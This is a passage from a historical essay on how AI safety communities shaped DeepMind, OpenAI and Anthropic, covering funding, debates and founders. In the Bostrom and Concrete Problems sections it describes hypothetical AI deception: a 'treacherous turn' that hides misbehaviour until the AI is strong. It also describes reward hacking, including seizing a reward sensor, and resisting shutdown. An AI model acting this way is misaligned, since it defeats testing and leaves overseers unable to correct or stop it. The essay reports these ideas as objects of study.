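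They disagreed about whether intelligence depends on a few deep principles or on a mass of accumulated detail, which affects what safety requires. If one project can leap ahead, the outcome depends entirely on the goals of its AI, but if thousands of firms advance together, law, property and competition will still shape it. Hibbard had assumed something close to the second case in 2003. The two men debated again in person at the trading firm Jane Street in 2011, and neither conceded. They did agree that their readers should sign up for cryonics.

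So far, several rival companies have stayed within months of one another and depend on vast supply chains, much as Hanson expected. But their systems came from one general learning method applied at growing scale, not from skills assembled piece by piece, which is closer to Yudkowsky's view. These facts don't show what will happen once AI does most of the work of improving AI.

### Legg and Yudkowsky on what comes first

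On September 30, 2008, shortly before that debate, Yudkowsky described in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008) how he had changed his mind about building superintelligence quickly. He dated the change to late 2002, when he looked back at his 1997 AI proposals and saw that they would have killed everyone if they had worked. He concluded that he had to stop and admit he was not ready to write code. He thought few AGI researchers would ever say this, because colleagues respect someone with a program, or at least a startup, and see no reason to invite anyone else to their conferences. He also took no comfort in being more careful than his competitors, since that did not mean he was careful enough.

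Legg, who had recently finished a doctorate on machine intelligence, objected in the comments. Yudkowsky and another reader, Vladimir Nesov, both answered him by name. Over several comments Legg made this argument:

1. People who try to solve safety without a concrete AGI design will probably miss important things.
2. Solving safety completely will take longer than building the first powerful AGI.
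3. Many groups are working on AI, and most researchers Legg had asked thought that worrying about AGI safety was "nuts."
4. A group that insists on solving safety first is therefore unlikely to finish first, and its work is unlikely to affect the future.
5. The first powerful AGI is probably the one that matters.
6. So the sensible aim is to make that first AGI as safe as possible, even if it falls short of proof.

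He said he would rather face a machine that would "only probably kill us" than one whose makers had never considered the question.

Yudkowsky's argument ran as follows:

1. Safety is a property of the whole design. Nobody can add it at the end as a module, and most ways of building an AGI cannot be made safe at all.
2. The target is so small that a near miss is as fatal as a wide one.
3. Nobody yet knows how to hit it, and the people who want to press ahead have not understood even the basic problems.
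4. The existence of reckless rivals changes none of this.
5. So a researcher should ignore the race and work on the problem until he knows how to solve it.

Nesov, whose reply Yudkowsky endorsed, compared the situation to guessing a 150-bit key. Someone who has worked out the first 100 bits cannot improve their chances by finding ten more at the last minute, because the key works only when complete. Nesov acknowledged that studying AGI designs might teach a safety researcher something, as long as nobody launched one.

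Yudkowsky's institute still planned to build the first AGI itself, and he was not yet asking anyone to give up AGI. He described Friendly AI research as AGI research that excluded unstable designs. He and Legg disagreed about the order of work and, more fundamentally, about whether safety comes in degrees. A careful group has good reason to be at the front if extra care makes a catastrophe somewhat less likely, but it only adds another competitor if partial care does not reduce the risk.

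Legg was right about his first premise. Most of today's practical safety methods work on large neural networks, and nobody in the thread proposed anything like them. In 2011 GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky made a similar point to the programmer Jaan Tallinn, saying that new tools for understanding intelligence might well make the Singularity Institute's work moot before anyone built an AGI (GiveWell, 2011).

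But a weakness in Legg's argument became clear only after others adopted it. Any group that thinks it is more careful than average can use the argument to justify starting a lab, and each new lab gives the others a reason to hurry.

Yudkowsky's position depended on a hope that turned out badly: he believed that anyone capable of building an AGI would eventually see the danger and stop, as he had. He thought there was a limit to how intelligent a person could be "and still be that stupid," and called this the last thread by which humanity's fate hung. A commenter answered that intelligent people can have different values, as oil executives do, and that an institution can pressure a moral person into serving its ends. Hibbard had made the same objection in 2003. Founders of later labs have mostly used some form of Legg's argument, and their critics have used Yudkowsky's.

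A year later, in an August 2009 blog post quoted in *2009 Shane Legg funding safe AGI*, Legg described what he would do with the money. He criticized the Singularity Institute for "betting on one horse, and a highly constrained horse at that." He preferred a kind of venture capital company for AGI that would back several promising teams and drop the ones that stalled. The company would develop general ideas about safety in the background until one team made serious progress, and then concentrate on making that team's design as safe as possible.

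Legg was still a familiar figure among transhumanists. On Halloween 2009 he gave a talk called "Machine Super Intelligence" at Birkbeck College in London to about fifty people from UKH+, a British transhumanist group. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) reports that he used his last slide to describe what might happen by the early 2020s.

### The August 2010 Summit

By then Legg was a researcher at University College London, where he had met Demis Hassabis, and the two were planning a company. They needed an investor who would take AGI seriously, and London had few. The institute had booked both of them to speak at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco on August 14 and 15, 2010, and Hassabis later said they went hoping to meet Thiel.

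Hassabis argued in his talk that AI researchers should use neuroscience to find out what the brain's main systems do and which algorithms those systems use, and borrow ideas from them without copying the brain cell by cell. Legg spoke about how to measure a machine's intelligence across many tasks.

Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel at a party in Thiel's San Francisco house. Hassabis had learned that Thiel played chess, so he started by talking about why the game had stayed interesting for centuries. He suggested that it was the tension between the bishop and the knight, which are worth about the same but move in completely different ways. Thiel invited them back the next day to pitch the company. He had doubts about a company in London, far from the investors and engineers he knew, but his venture firm, Founders Fund, invested $2.25 million. Hassabis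 and Legg founded DeepMind that year with Mustafa Suleyman, a friend of Hassabis's family who had worked on social policy.

The two fullest accounts agree on how DeepMind was introduced to Thiel. Hagey (2025) credited Yudkowsky with connecting them in *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, a Wired article related to her Altman biography *The Optimist*. Sebastian Mallaby described the same chain of introductions, from Legg to Yudkowsky to Thiel, in his Hassabis biography *The Infinity Machine* (2026), according to *Book Review* on the blog Millicosm. Cade Metz had already reported Yudkowsky's introduction in The New York Times in 2021.

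Hagey and Mallaby differ on how much it mattered. Hagey's headline credits one friendship with launching a revolution, while Mallaby wrote that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd," in a passage that the LessWrong *Book review* quotes. Both writers had reasons for their emphasis. Hagey was tracing the influences on Altman, and a line from Yudkowsky through Thiel suits that story. Mallaby drew on more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis, according to his employer's announcement, *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*. Hassabis was then running a large part of Google and may not have wanted to credit a futurist conference with his start. The Wire's review, *No, the People Who Are Building AI Don't Know What They Are Doing*, says that Mallaby's admiration sometimes turned into advocacy.

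Still, the two versions are compatible. Unlike Hassabis, Legg belonged to the futurist crowd, and DeepMind's first large investment came through his contacts. This is the first complete path from the online communities to a frontier lab, and named witnesses have described nearly every step. It remains unclear whether the founders would have found another backer.

Legg spoke openly about his fears of AI after co-founding DeepMind. In an interview that the LessWrong member Alexander Kruel published in June 2011, Legg gave a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by 2028. When Kruel asked how likely such an AI was to cause human extinction soon afterward, Legg said maybe 5 percent, maybe 50, and that nobody had a good estimate. He ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen. Because he said this years before DeepMind was famous, it is much better evidence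 of his motives than a founder's later recollections would be.

### What came from outside the communities

Hassabis owed most of his ideas to games and neuroscience. He was a chess prodigy who designed video games as a teenager and later founded a studio, Elixir. Its main game was meant to have hundreds of characters with their own personalities, but the computers of the time could not run it as planned, and the studio closed. According to the Millicosm *Book Review*, he came away from writing rules for such characters convinced that rules would never produce powerful AI. He took a doctorate in neuroscience at University College London, then joined its Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit, which the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had founded in 1998. He met Legg at the unit, which had no ties to SL4.

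Legg's technical ideas also came from academic research. In Switzerland he had worked under Marcus Hutter, a theorist of AI, and the two proposed a formal definition of machine intelligence:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the machine and μ is an environment, such as a game or any other task that gives rewards. V is the total reward the machine can expect to earn in that environment, and K is the length of the shortest computer program that describes the environment. The sum runs over every environment a computer could simulate, and the weight 2^(−K) makes simple environments count more than complicated ones. A chess program scores badly because it earns little reward outside chess. Nobody can calculate the sum exactly, since there is no general way to find K, but the formula gives a precise meaning to the "general" in AGI. The communities helped a little through the Singularity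 Institute's Canadian affiliate, which awarded Legg a $10,000 prize for his research in 2008.

DeepMind's first success looks like a workable version of that definition. Its researchers chose old Atari video games, which offered many different tasks, each with a score. Their program received only the pixels on the screen and the score. A neural network estimated how many points each joystick move would eventually bring. The program usually chose the move with the highest estimate, then adjusted the network toward the result. It also stored past moves and kept retraining on random samples of them, so that it didn't learn only from the last few seconds of play. In December 2013 the team reported results on seven games. The program used the same design and settings for all of them, and beat earlier methods on six and an expert human player on three.

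The Atari program used deep learning and reinforcement learning, both of which came from universities. Volodymyr Mnih, the lead author, had studied under Hinton in Toronto, and Koray Kavukcuoglu under Yann LeCun in New York. David Silver, an old friend of Hassabis from Elixir, had studied reinforcement learning in Alberta. No part of the program depends on the Friendly AI theory that Yudkowsky had been developing since 2001. The communities gave DeepMind a strongly motivated co-founder, a name for its goal and its first big investment, but its science and most of its scientists came from academic labs.

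### Tallinn, Musk and the sale to Google

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, read Yudkowsky's essays in 2009, arranged to meet him and soon began donating to the Singularity Institute. He also became an early investor in DeepMind, so he was funding both sides of the 2008 argument. He has said he invested in AI companies, later including Anthropic, to have a voice for safety inside them and to take the place of investors who cared less about it. Legg's 2009 plan relied on the same idea, that whoever funds an AGI project can steer it.

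Elon Musk, who knew Thiel from PayPal, also invested. He said in 2014 that he had put money into AI companies to keep an eye on the technology, not for the return. His stake was small, but according to both reviews of Mallaby's book, he boasted about it to Larry Page, Google's co-founder, which may have prompted Google's interest in the company.

The investors' influence lasted only as long as their money could fund DeepMind. After Hinton's group won an image-recognition contest in 2012 with a neural network, large companies began bidding for the few people who understood the method, and salaries rose. Thiel had liked DeepMind in 2010 partly because few others did. By late 2012, according to the LessWrong *Book review*, he had declined to invest further because the company had become too expensive and too mainstream. Hassabis was spending about half his time raising money in California and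 hated doing it.

Facebook offered more for DeepMind than Google did, but Hassabis turned it down after a conversation in which Mark Zuckerberg seemed no more excited by AI than by virtual reality or 3D printing. Musk also tried to buy the company and took the refusal badly. Hassabis chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power. The sale became public in January 2014, with reported prices between $400 million and $650 million.

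On LessWrong, where members still thought of DeepMind as Legg's company, *Google may be trying to take over the world* asked whether anyone had "had a polite word" with Google about not killing everyone by accident. DeepMind's founders had already made the sale conditional on a ban on military uses of their technology and on a board to oversee its ethics and safety. Suleyman pushed hardest for the board, although he had never shared the community's belief in an approaching superintelligence. Hassabis wanted one because he hoped that a single elite team, working together as the physicists of the Manhattan Project had, would build AGI before a race could start, and such a team would need somebody to answer to.

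Google never published the board's membership. Hassabis invited Musk to join the board, partly to repair relations after the failed bid, and Musk hosted a meeting at SpaceX, his rocket company. By the end of 2015, Musk was backing a rival lab. In 2026, the Millicosm reviewer called the arrangement "a complete failure" and noted that DeepMind no longer has an oversight committee and that Google sells military technology to the government.

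## 2009 to 2019: effective altruist funding and the founding of OpenAI

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky posted a long critique on LessWrong explaining why his charity evaluator, GiveWell, would not recommend the Singularity Institute, which GiveWell's followers had been asking about for years. He made this decision although he took AI seriously. In a 2010 post on the GiveWell blog, he had written that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the discussion. By 2017 he was directing one of the largest grant programs on AI risk, and its biggest grant had gone to OpenAI, which was trying to build AGI.

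### Karnofsky's objections and the institute's replies

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90 percent even if the institute had a formal argument that its AI would be Friendly and 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked it. He quoted Wei Dai's comparison with cryptography, where researchers prove a system secure and then find that the proof, or their definition of "secure," was wrong. Cryptographers have had decades to learn from such mistakes, but the builders of a superintelligence might get only one attempt. Karnofsky thought that complex plans usually fail without feedback, and he objected that the institute wanted to risk the world on a theory that nobody could test first.

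Karnofsky's best-known objection was based on the difference between a "tool" and an "agent." Both calculate which action would best achieve some goal, given the available data. An agent then takes that action, while a tool displays the result, with its reasoning and the alternatives, and lets a person decide. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings, and the program has no motive to trick anyone. Nearly all existing software could run this way, so Karnofsky expected that an AGI could too. People could then use a tool-AGI to work out how to build a safe agent, which would probably make the institute's theory obsolete. He thought the institute had ignored this possibility and was encouraging people to build the more dangerous kind of AI.

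Some of the institute's supporters had told Karnofsky that an AGI would come from a program that rewrites itself, and that such a program would have to be an agent. He answered that the rewriting could stop after a set number of rounds and produce a new tool. Others expected developers to choose agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. He replied that developers that reckless would not slow down to apply a theory of Friendly AI either, so the world would need security measures against them.

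Karnofsky also saw no sign that the institute's staff were suited to the task they had set themselves, and he suspected that withholding money would do more for its mission than giving it. He rejected the argument, which many donors had made to him, that the stakes were so high that even a tiny chance of success would justify a gift. He noted that prominent people at the institute rejected it too.

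Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, read a draft and agreed with much of it. He thought the complaints were either correct, especially about the institute's past competence, or mistaken in ways the institute had never clearly explained in writing. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky argued that Google Maps is safe because its goal is simple and a driver can judge the route. But a program looking for a cure for cancer, he wrote, has to pick a few plans out of an immense number and predict their effects on everything people care about. Nobody could check such a plan by reading it, so the program would need a good model of human wishes, and building one was the problem the institute had started with.

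Events have partly supported both men. Language models mostly answered questions for several years before companies let them act on their own, so something like tools did come first. But companies then built agents, because customers wanted models that could do work as well as describe it. Karnofsky had also assumed that people could inspect a tool's reasoning, but researchers still can't fully do this with large neural networks.

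### Bostrom's institute and *Superintelligence*

While Yudkowsky was writing for blogs, Bostrom was making similar worries respectable at Oxford. *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (Ough 2025) traces the money for the Future of Humanity Institute to James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, then the largest gift in its history. A small part of it paid for a few researchers for three years. Bostrom hired Anders Sandberg, a fellow Extropian, and later Drexler. They had no teaching duties, and over time they felt less pressure to publish in academic journals.

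At first, the institute worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement. Another early hire, the philosopher Toby Ord, was giving away most of his income to fight neglected diseases in poor countries. In 2009 he met a graduate student now called William MacAskill, and they started Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their earnings to effective charities. This was one of the beginnings of effective altruism. Ord's colleagues were studying human extinction, and Bostrom had argued that the future could hold so many happy lives that reducing existential risk was the best way to do good. Effective altruists gradually adopted that argument, along with the institute's interest in AI.

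*Superintelligence* grew out of one chapter of a book Bostrom was writing about catastrophic risks. Like Yudkowsky, he thought a superintelligence could have almost any goal, even one as trivial as making paperclips. Whatever its goal, it would have reasons to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off. Testing would not show whether it was safe, because an AI that understood its situation might behave well until it was strong enough to stop pretending. Bostrom called this the "treacherous turn."

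Most of this would have been familiar to a reader of Yudkowsky's blog posts. But Bostrom was an Oxford professor, Oxford University Press published the book in 2014, and he wrote more cautiously than Yudkowsky did. It became a bestseller, and Musk and Bill Gates publicly praised it. According to Ough, Bostrom's talent for fables helped. The book opens with one about sparrows who look for an owl's egg, hoping to raise a helper, before they have worked out how to tame an owl. Bostrom's institute kept growing for several years, then fell out with Oxford's philosophy faculty and closed in 2024.

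### Puerto Rico and Musk's $10 million

In 2014 Tallinn, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and others founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. In January 2015 it held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico, where leading academics and researchers from company labs, including DeepMind's founders, spent several days with Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Musk. The earlier Singularity Summits had mostly attracted people already interested in superintelligence.

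Participants then signed an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial," and thousands of other people added their names. The letter did not mention extinction, so people could sign it without accepting Bostrom's conclusions. Days later Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research grants. Nearly 300 teams applied, and reviewers chose 37 projects. Academics could now get grants to work on AI safety without joining an organization like MIRI. The number of applications shows that the subject was no longer embarrassing, but not how many researchers feared superintelligence, since academics apply for most of the funding available to them.

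### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

By this time Karnofsky was running Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which had grown out of GiveWell. It mainly gave away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2016 Karnofsky described his change of mind in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*.

In 2012 he had assumed that any subject so important must have experts. Few of them endorsed the institute's arguments, so he inferred that they had strong objections they weren't bothering to publish, and he guessed that tool AI was one. In 2013 he moved to San Francisco and met people who worked in machine learning, who told him that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the subject or afraid of seeming unserious, and had no particular reasons for dismissing it.

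Karnofsky skimmed *Superintelligence* before its release and found its message very similar to the institute's, though clearer and more careful. He expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it, but Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, agreed that there was a "value alignment problem," the problem of giving an AI goals that match human values. The criticisms Karnofsky read did not persuade him, and none of the researchers used his distinction between tools and agents. The reports from Puerto Rico convinced him that researchers were not holding back other objections. He concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the subject than Bostrom and MIRI's staff.

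Bostrom's arguments were close to ones Karnofsky had already rejected, and he had mainly changed his mind about how other people responded to them. Credible people now accepted some of the arguments, and nobody seemed able to refute the rest. The lack of a refutation was weak evidence, because he had found that few researchers had thought about the matter. His technical reasons were better. He had learned that reinforcement learning might make agents easier to build than tools, and that deep learning made software much harder to inspect than he had assumed.

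Open Philanthropy made AI risk a major priority in May 2016, which Karnofsky (2016) announced in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He made the case in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He saw at least a 10 percent chance that someone would develop "transformative" AI within 20 years, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Few funders were working on its dangers. His staff had asked 35 AI researchers for their views and spoken with 25. They met fewer strong skeptics than they expected, although several prominent researchers who seemed likely to be skeptical declined to talk. Karnofsky worried that he was in an "echo chamber" with his technical advisers and the effective altruists.

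Karnofsky also thought that government regulation of AI would probably be useless or harmful at that stage. He was wary of paying people to discuss the misuse of AI, because they would have an incentive to attract attention and might bring on regulation too early. Hibbard had argued in 2003 that only a strong public movement could make AI safe. Karnofsky instead wanted to pay for research, expert analysis and good relations with leading AI scientists, so from the start the new funding favored work within the AI field over public campaigning.

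### Safety as machine learning research

In June 2016 researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, both then at Google, were its lead authors, and Paul Christiano, who had written about AI alignment for years, was another. They used the example of a robot that cleans an office to describe five problems:

- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because going around it would take longer.
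- Reward hacking: a robot that earns points for seeing no mess covers the mess up, or closes its eyes.
- Scalable oversight: nobody has time to check everything the robot throws away, so it has to learn from occasional feedback.
- Safe exploration: a robot that experiments with new ways of mopping should not try a wet mop on an electrical outlet.
- Distributional shift: habits that the robot learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

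A researcher could run experiments on any of these problems without having an opinion about superintelligence, but the problems are closely related to the older fears. Karnofsky described an extreme form of reward hacking, in which a system takes control of the sensor that reports its reward and then resists being shut down. He added that this behavior might appear only once the system was capable enough, in which case the system could pass every earlier test.

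The paper followed the approach Legg had defended against Yudkowsky in 2008, which was to study the systems people were building and make them somewhat safer. It brought machine learning researchers into the field in a way that Friendly AI theory never had. It did not answer Yudkowsky's objection that partial safety may be worthless against a superintelligence, and researchers could now build a career in AI safety without addressing it.

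### The ideas behind OpenAI

Musk read *Superintelligence* in the summer of 2014 and tweeted that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes." In February and March 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the startup accelerator Y Combinator, wrote two blog posts on the subject. He called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, recommended Bostrom's book and asked the US government to regulate the technology. The people he thanked for reading drafts included Amodei, Karnofsky and Muehlhauser, who was still running MIRI. OpenAI's third main organizer, Greg Brockman, had been chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe and had taken part in a LessWrong reading group. Altman's acknowledgments, published months before OpenAI existed, are strong evidence of his ties to these communities, while Brockman's part in the reading group shows only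 that he knew their ideas.

The founders' emails show what they did with these ideas. Many became public through Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, which went to trial in 2026. Field reported in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* that the case brought out exhibits dating back to 2015. OpenAI had already published other emails to rebut Musk. The collection is incomplete because each side chose the emails that helped its case, but the founders wrote them to one another at the time of the events.

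On May 25, 2015, Altman told Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. "I think the answer is almost definitely not," he wrote, according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation on LessWrong. He thought somebody other than Google should therefore do it first, and he proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI." A month later he suggested holding back a public letter on regulation until the project was under way. His case for the project was nearly the same as Legg's 2008 argument for having a more careful group finish first, though he may have reached it independently. Legg's lab was now one of the competitors Altman wanted to beat.

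The founders' remedy owed much less to the communities. They wanted to spread AI widely, as an extension of "individual human wills," so that no single company could control it. Scott Alexander, a rationalist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, criticized the plan within a week of OpenAI's launch in December 2015. He argued that if safe AI is harder to build than dangerous AI and progress comes suddenly, publishing everything helps whoever is least careful. On January 2, 2016, an acquaintance sent Musk the post, and Musk forwarded it to his co-founders. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied within the hour that it would make sense to be "less open" as AI came closer. But he wrote that sharing research was the right strategy for now, partly because it helped with recruitment, and Musk agreed.

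### Money and people from Silicon Valley

The founders first planned to put the lab inside Y Combinator and pay its researchers partly in the accelerator's stock, but Musk insisted on an independent organization. He thought a launch announcement of $100 million would sound "hopeless" next to Google's and Facebook's spending, so he told the others to announce $1 billion and promised to cover whatever nobody else gave. *The Founding of OpenAI*, a podcast with the biographer Keach Hagey, lists Thiel and Jessica Livingston, a co-founder of Y Combinator, among the backers. Thiel had also been an important donor to the Singularity Institute, but most of the announced money came from technology investors with no such history.

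OpenAI never received the full $1 billion. According to its own figures, which Fortune (2024) reported, Musk gave the nonprofit less than $45 million and other donors gave more than $90 million.

OpenAI's scientists mostly came from mainstream machine learning. Brockman recalled on his blog that after an August 2015 dinner with Musk, Altman, Sutskever and a few others, the project still needed a technical visionary. Sutskever, then at Google, took that role. He was one of the three researchers behind the 2012 image-recognition program that set off the bidding for neural-network experts. Altman told Fortune (2025) that he had "stalked" Sutskever at a conference and caught him in a hallway. Other founding researchers, such as John Schulman and Andrej Karpathy, had built their reputations at universities.

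Some of OpenAI's founding researchers gave up a great deal of money to join. OpenAI first offered the founding team $175,000 a year. Brockman wrote in an email that Facebook had verbally offered one member, Wojciech Zaremba, about $1.25 million. On the morning of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was preparing large counteroffers, and OpenAI soon raised every founding salary by $100,000. The researchers cared about OpenAI's mission, but many also wanted to work with Sutskever and publish freely, so their willingness to accept less money doesn't show that they shared Bostrom's fears.

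The early emails mention DeepMind often. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that a DeepMind victory would be "really bad news." Musk and Altman started OpenAI partly because they feared DeepMind, which had itself started with the help of money and introductions from the futurist communities.

People from the communities arrived a little later and went mainly into safety research. Amodei joined OpenAI in 2016, and Christiano followed in early 2017. That year Christiano, Amodei, Legg and others published a way to train an AI on goals that nobody can write down. People repeatedly pick the better of two short clips of the system's behavior. A second network learns to predict their choices, and its predictions serve as the system's reward. OpenAI later used a version of this method to turn language models into helpful assistants. The method is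 probably the communities' most important technical contribution to the labs' products, and it made those products much easier to sell.

### The $30 million grant

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) announced that it had recommended $30 million for OpenAI over three years. Karnofsky would join the board and, with one other member, oversee the lab's work on safety and governance. OpenAI had originally asked only about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with the larger proposal.

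Open Philanthropy expected its partnership with OpenAI to do more good than the money. It wanted to be closely involved with an organization that was trying to build transformative AI, did leading research and employed top scientists, and it thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted that description best. It also thought that if transformative AI came within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any group that worked only on risk. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and argue for research on alignment and future policy problems. Open Philanthropy also hoped the connection would give work on AI risk "legitimacy" and improve the careers of researchers who cared about that risk.

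Open Philanthropy acknowledged on the page that it had disagreed with OpenAI's emphasis, at its launch, on distributing AI broadly, which it thought could turn out to be dangerous. It listed Alexander's blog post among its sources. By 2017, it was no longer aware of any clear disagreement with OpenAI.

MIRI received $3.75 million over three years that October, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*. Open Philanthropy, the movement's biggest funder, was giving OpenAI eight times as much as it gave MIRI, which had warned about the dangers of AI earlier.

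Near the end of the page, Open Philanthropy disclosed that Amodei and Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were also its technical advisers. They lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. She joined OpenAI the following year. Besides these personal ties, the advisers' role was also a problem, because Open Philanthropy said it had relied largely on its technical advisers, at least two of whom worked at OpenAI, when it judged OpenAI to be one of the two leading labs. According to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing such disclosures in August 2017 to protect the privacy of its staff and grantees, and it removed most of the older ones.

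### Influence or co-optation

Moskovitz, whose money paid for the grant, has defended it in comments on the Effective Altruism Forum. He puts the probability that OpenAI would not have started without it at "effectively 0%"; OpenAI was already more than a year old when the grant was made. He thinks that without the $30 million, OpenAI would have sought investors and set up a commercial arm before 2019, or its original backers would have given more. In his telling, Altman was not desperate for cash and had simply invited Open Philanthropy to join in, and Karnofsky, on the board, was "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and pressing the other leaders to think about them. Moskovitz hopes that this slowed AI development slightly.

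Most critics of the grant accept that OpenAI would have existed without it. But they argue that the money let the lab run more experiments before it needed investors, which improved its chance of getting a result impressive enough to attract them. They also object that, by endorsing a lab that was racing Google, the main funder of AI safety signaled to young researchers who worried about AI that working there was a responsible choice. Karnofsky himself had warned in 2016 that institutions might end up "racing" to deploy powerful AI and skimp on precautions.

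The founders' emails strengthen the critics' point about money. Moskovitz suggests that OpenAI could have drawn on the rest of the promised billion, but in September 2017, six months after the grant, Musk told his co-founders that he would stop funding them unless they committed to stay. He resigned from the board the following February. If the donations that OpenAI reported include Open Philanthropy's, the grant was roughly a fifth of what the nonprofit raised. The later payments were due as Musk, its most prominent donor, was leaving. OpenAI would probably have survived without the grant, but the amount was not trivial.

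There is less evidence about what the board seat achieved. Musk and his co-founders spent the late summer of 2017 negotiating over a for-profit company and who would control it. On September 22 Shivon Zilis, an OpenAI adviser who reported to Musk, passed on Altman's account that Karnofsky was "irked" by the for-profit plan and might give substantially more if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. Altman mentioned $100 million, though Karnofsky had not firmly committed. The plan had collapsed two days earlier because Sutskever and Brockman feared it would let Musk become a dictator over AGI. So Karnofsky apparently tried to use Open Philanthropy's money as leverage, but the founders settled the question among themselves. In 2019 OpenAI created a commercial arm under the nonprofit's control.

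Selznick's distinction between real power and a share of the responsibility fits this case well. Karnofsky had one vote on a board whose other members included the people running the lab, and he could offer money that OpenAI would soon be able to get from much richer investors. Open Philanthropy had planned to ask after three years whether the partnership had made a concrete difference. Moskovitz later wrote that he was unsure what he could legally share, and that it is hard to prove what any one board member changed. He may well be right, but outsiders still have no documented decision that OpenAI made differently because Karnofsky was on the board.

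OpenAI benefited more clearly from the grant, which brought it money with few conditions, the approval of its most likely critics, and access to a community from which it was already hiring. On the public evidence, the grant was closer to co-optation than to influence, although nobody seems to have planned it that way. Open Philanthropy itself proposed the board seat and expected to steer the lab.

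The personal ties outlasted the grant. Christiano has since joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, after Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, left OpenAI with her brother to start a competitor.

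## 2020 to 2024: the founding of Anthropic, the FTX collapse and the OpenAI board crisis

In December 2020 Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left to start Anthropic with his sister Daniela, OpenAI's vice president of safety and policy. Several people who had just built GPT-3, then the largest language model of its kind, went with them. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) reported that at least nine other OpenAI employees had joined the siblings by June 2021. Seven of the group count as Anthropic's founders.

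Accounts differ on why Anthropic's founders left OpenAI. The Financial Times reported in May 2021, citing two people familiar with the split, that it followed differences over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 (quoted in Matuschak, *Anthropic AI*). Daniela Amodei said in 2022 that the group "really just wanted the opportunity" to do focused research together. Dario Amodei told Fortune in 2023 that they had shared two beliefs, that models would keep improving with more computing power and that computing power alone would not give them good values. In 2024 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that they had not left over the Microsoft deal, or over commercialization as such, since he had helped to commercialize GPT-3 himself. He thought it was unproductive to keep arguing with someone else's vision, and better to leave with people he trusted and pursue his own.

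Ilya Sutskever gave a less flattering account in a 2023 memo to OpenAI's board. He wrote that Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Greg Brockman fired, and that Sam Altman had neither agreed nor refused. Sutskever heard this from another executive, Mira Murati, and later testified that he did not know Amodei's exact conditions. The memo doesn't contradict the founders' account, because people who believe that an AGI's values depend on its builders have a reason to want to be in charge.

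### Old ties and a new label

Dario Amodei had long-standing ties to these communities. He was among the first fifty people to sign the Giving What We Can pledge. In 2012 he commented on a draft of Holden Karnofsky's critique of the Singularity Institute, and Karnofsky thanked him by name in it. Huxiu's *了不起的盖茨比* (2026), a Chinese essay on Anthropic's origins, reports that he gave $10,000 through GiveWell in 2009 for health charities in Africa. The essay is hostile and names few sources, but it is consistent with the better-documented ties. His work for Open Philanthropy and his family tie to Karnofsky came later.

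Anthropic also drew directors, trustees and employees from these communities. Luke Muehlhauser, who had run the Singularity Institute and then moved to Open Philanthropy, sat on Anthropic's board until 2024. When Anthropic set up a trust in 2023 to choose some of its directors, the first five trustees included a former managing director of GiveWell, the head of an effective altruist charity, and Paul Christiano. Kevin Roose of The New York Times reported that year that many of the early employees were effective altruists. But some founders had more ordinary backgrounds. Jared Kaplan was a physics professor, and Jack Clark had been a technology journalist.

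In 2025 Daniela Amodei told Wired that she was no expert on effective altruism, did not identify with the terminology and thought it "a bit of an outdated term." Her husband, Karnofsky, had joined Anthropic's staff a few months earlier. Her answer is misleading about Anthropic's origins, although she is entitled to decline the label for herself, and a company with thousands of employees and many large customers is not an effective altruist organization in any useful sense. The label had also become damaging by 2025, because the public associated it with the FTX fraud and the failed attempt to fire Sam Altman from OpenAI.

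### The case for another lab

Anthropic's founders justified the company with a three-premise argument. They set out versions of it in interviews and in a long March 2023 statement of the company's views on safety.

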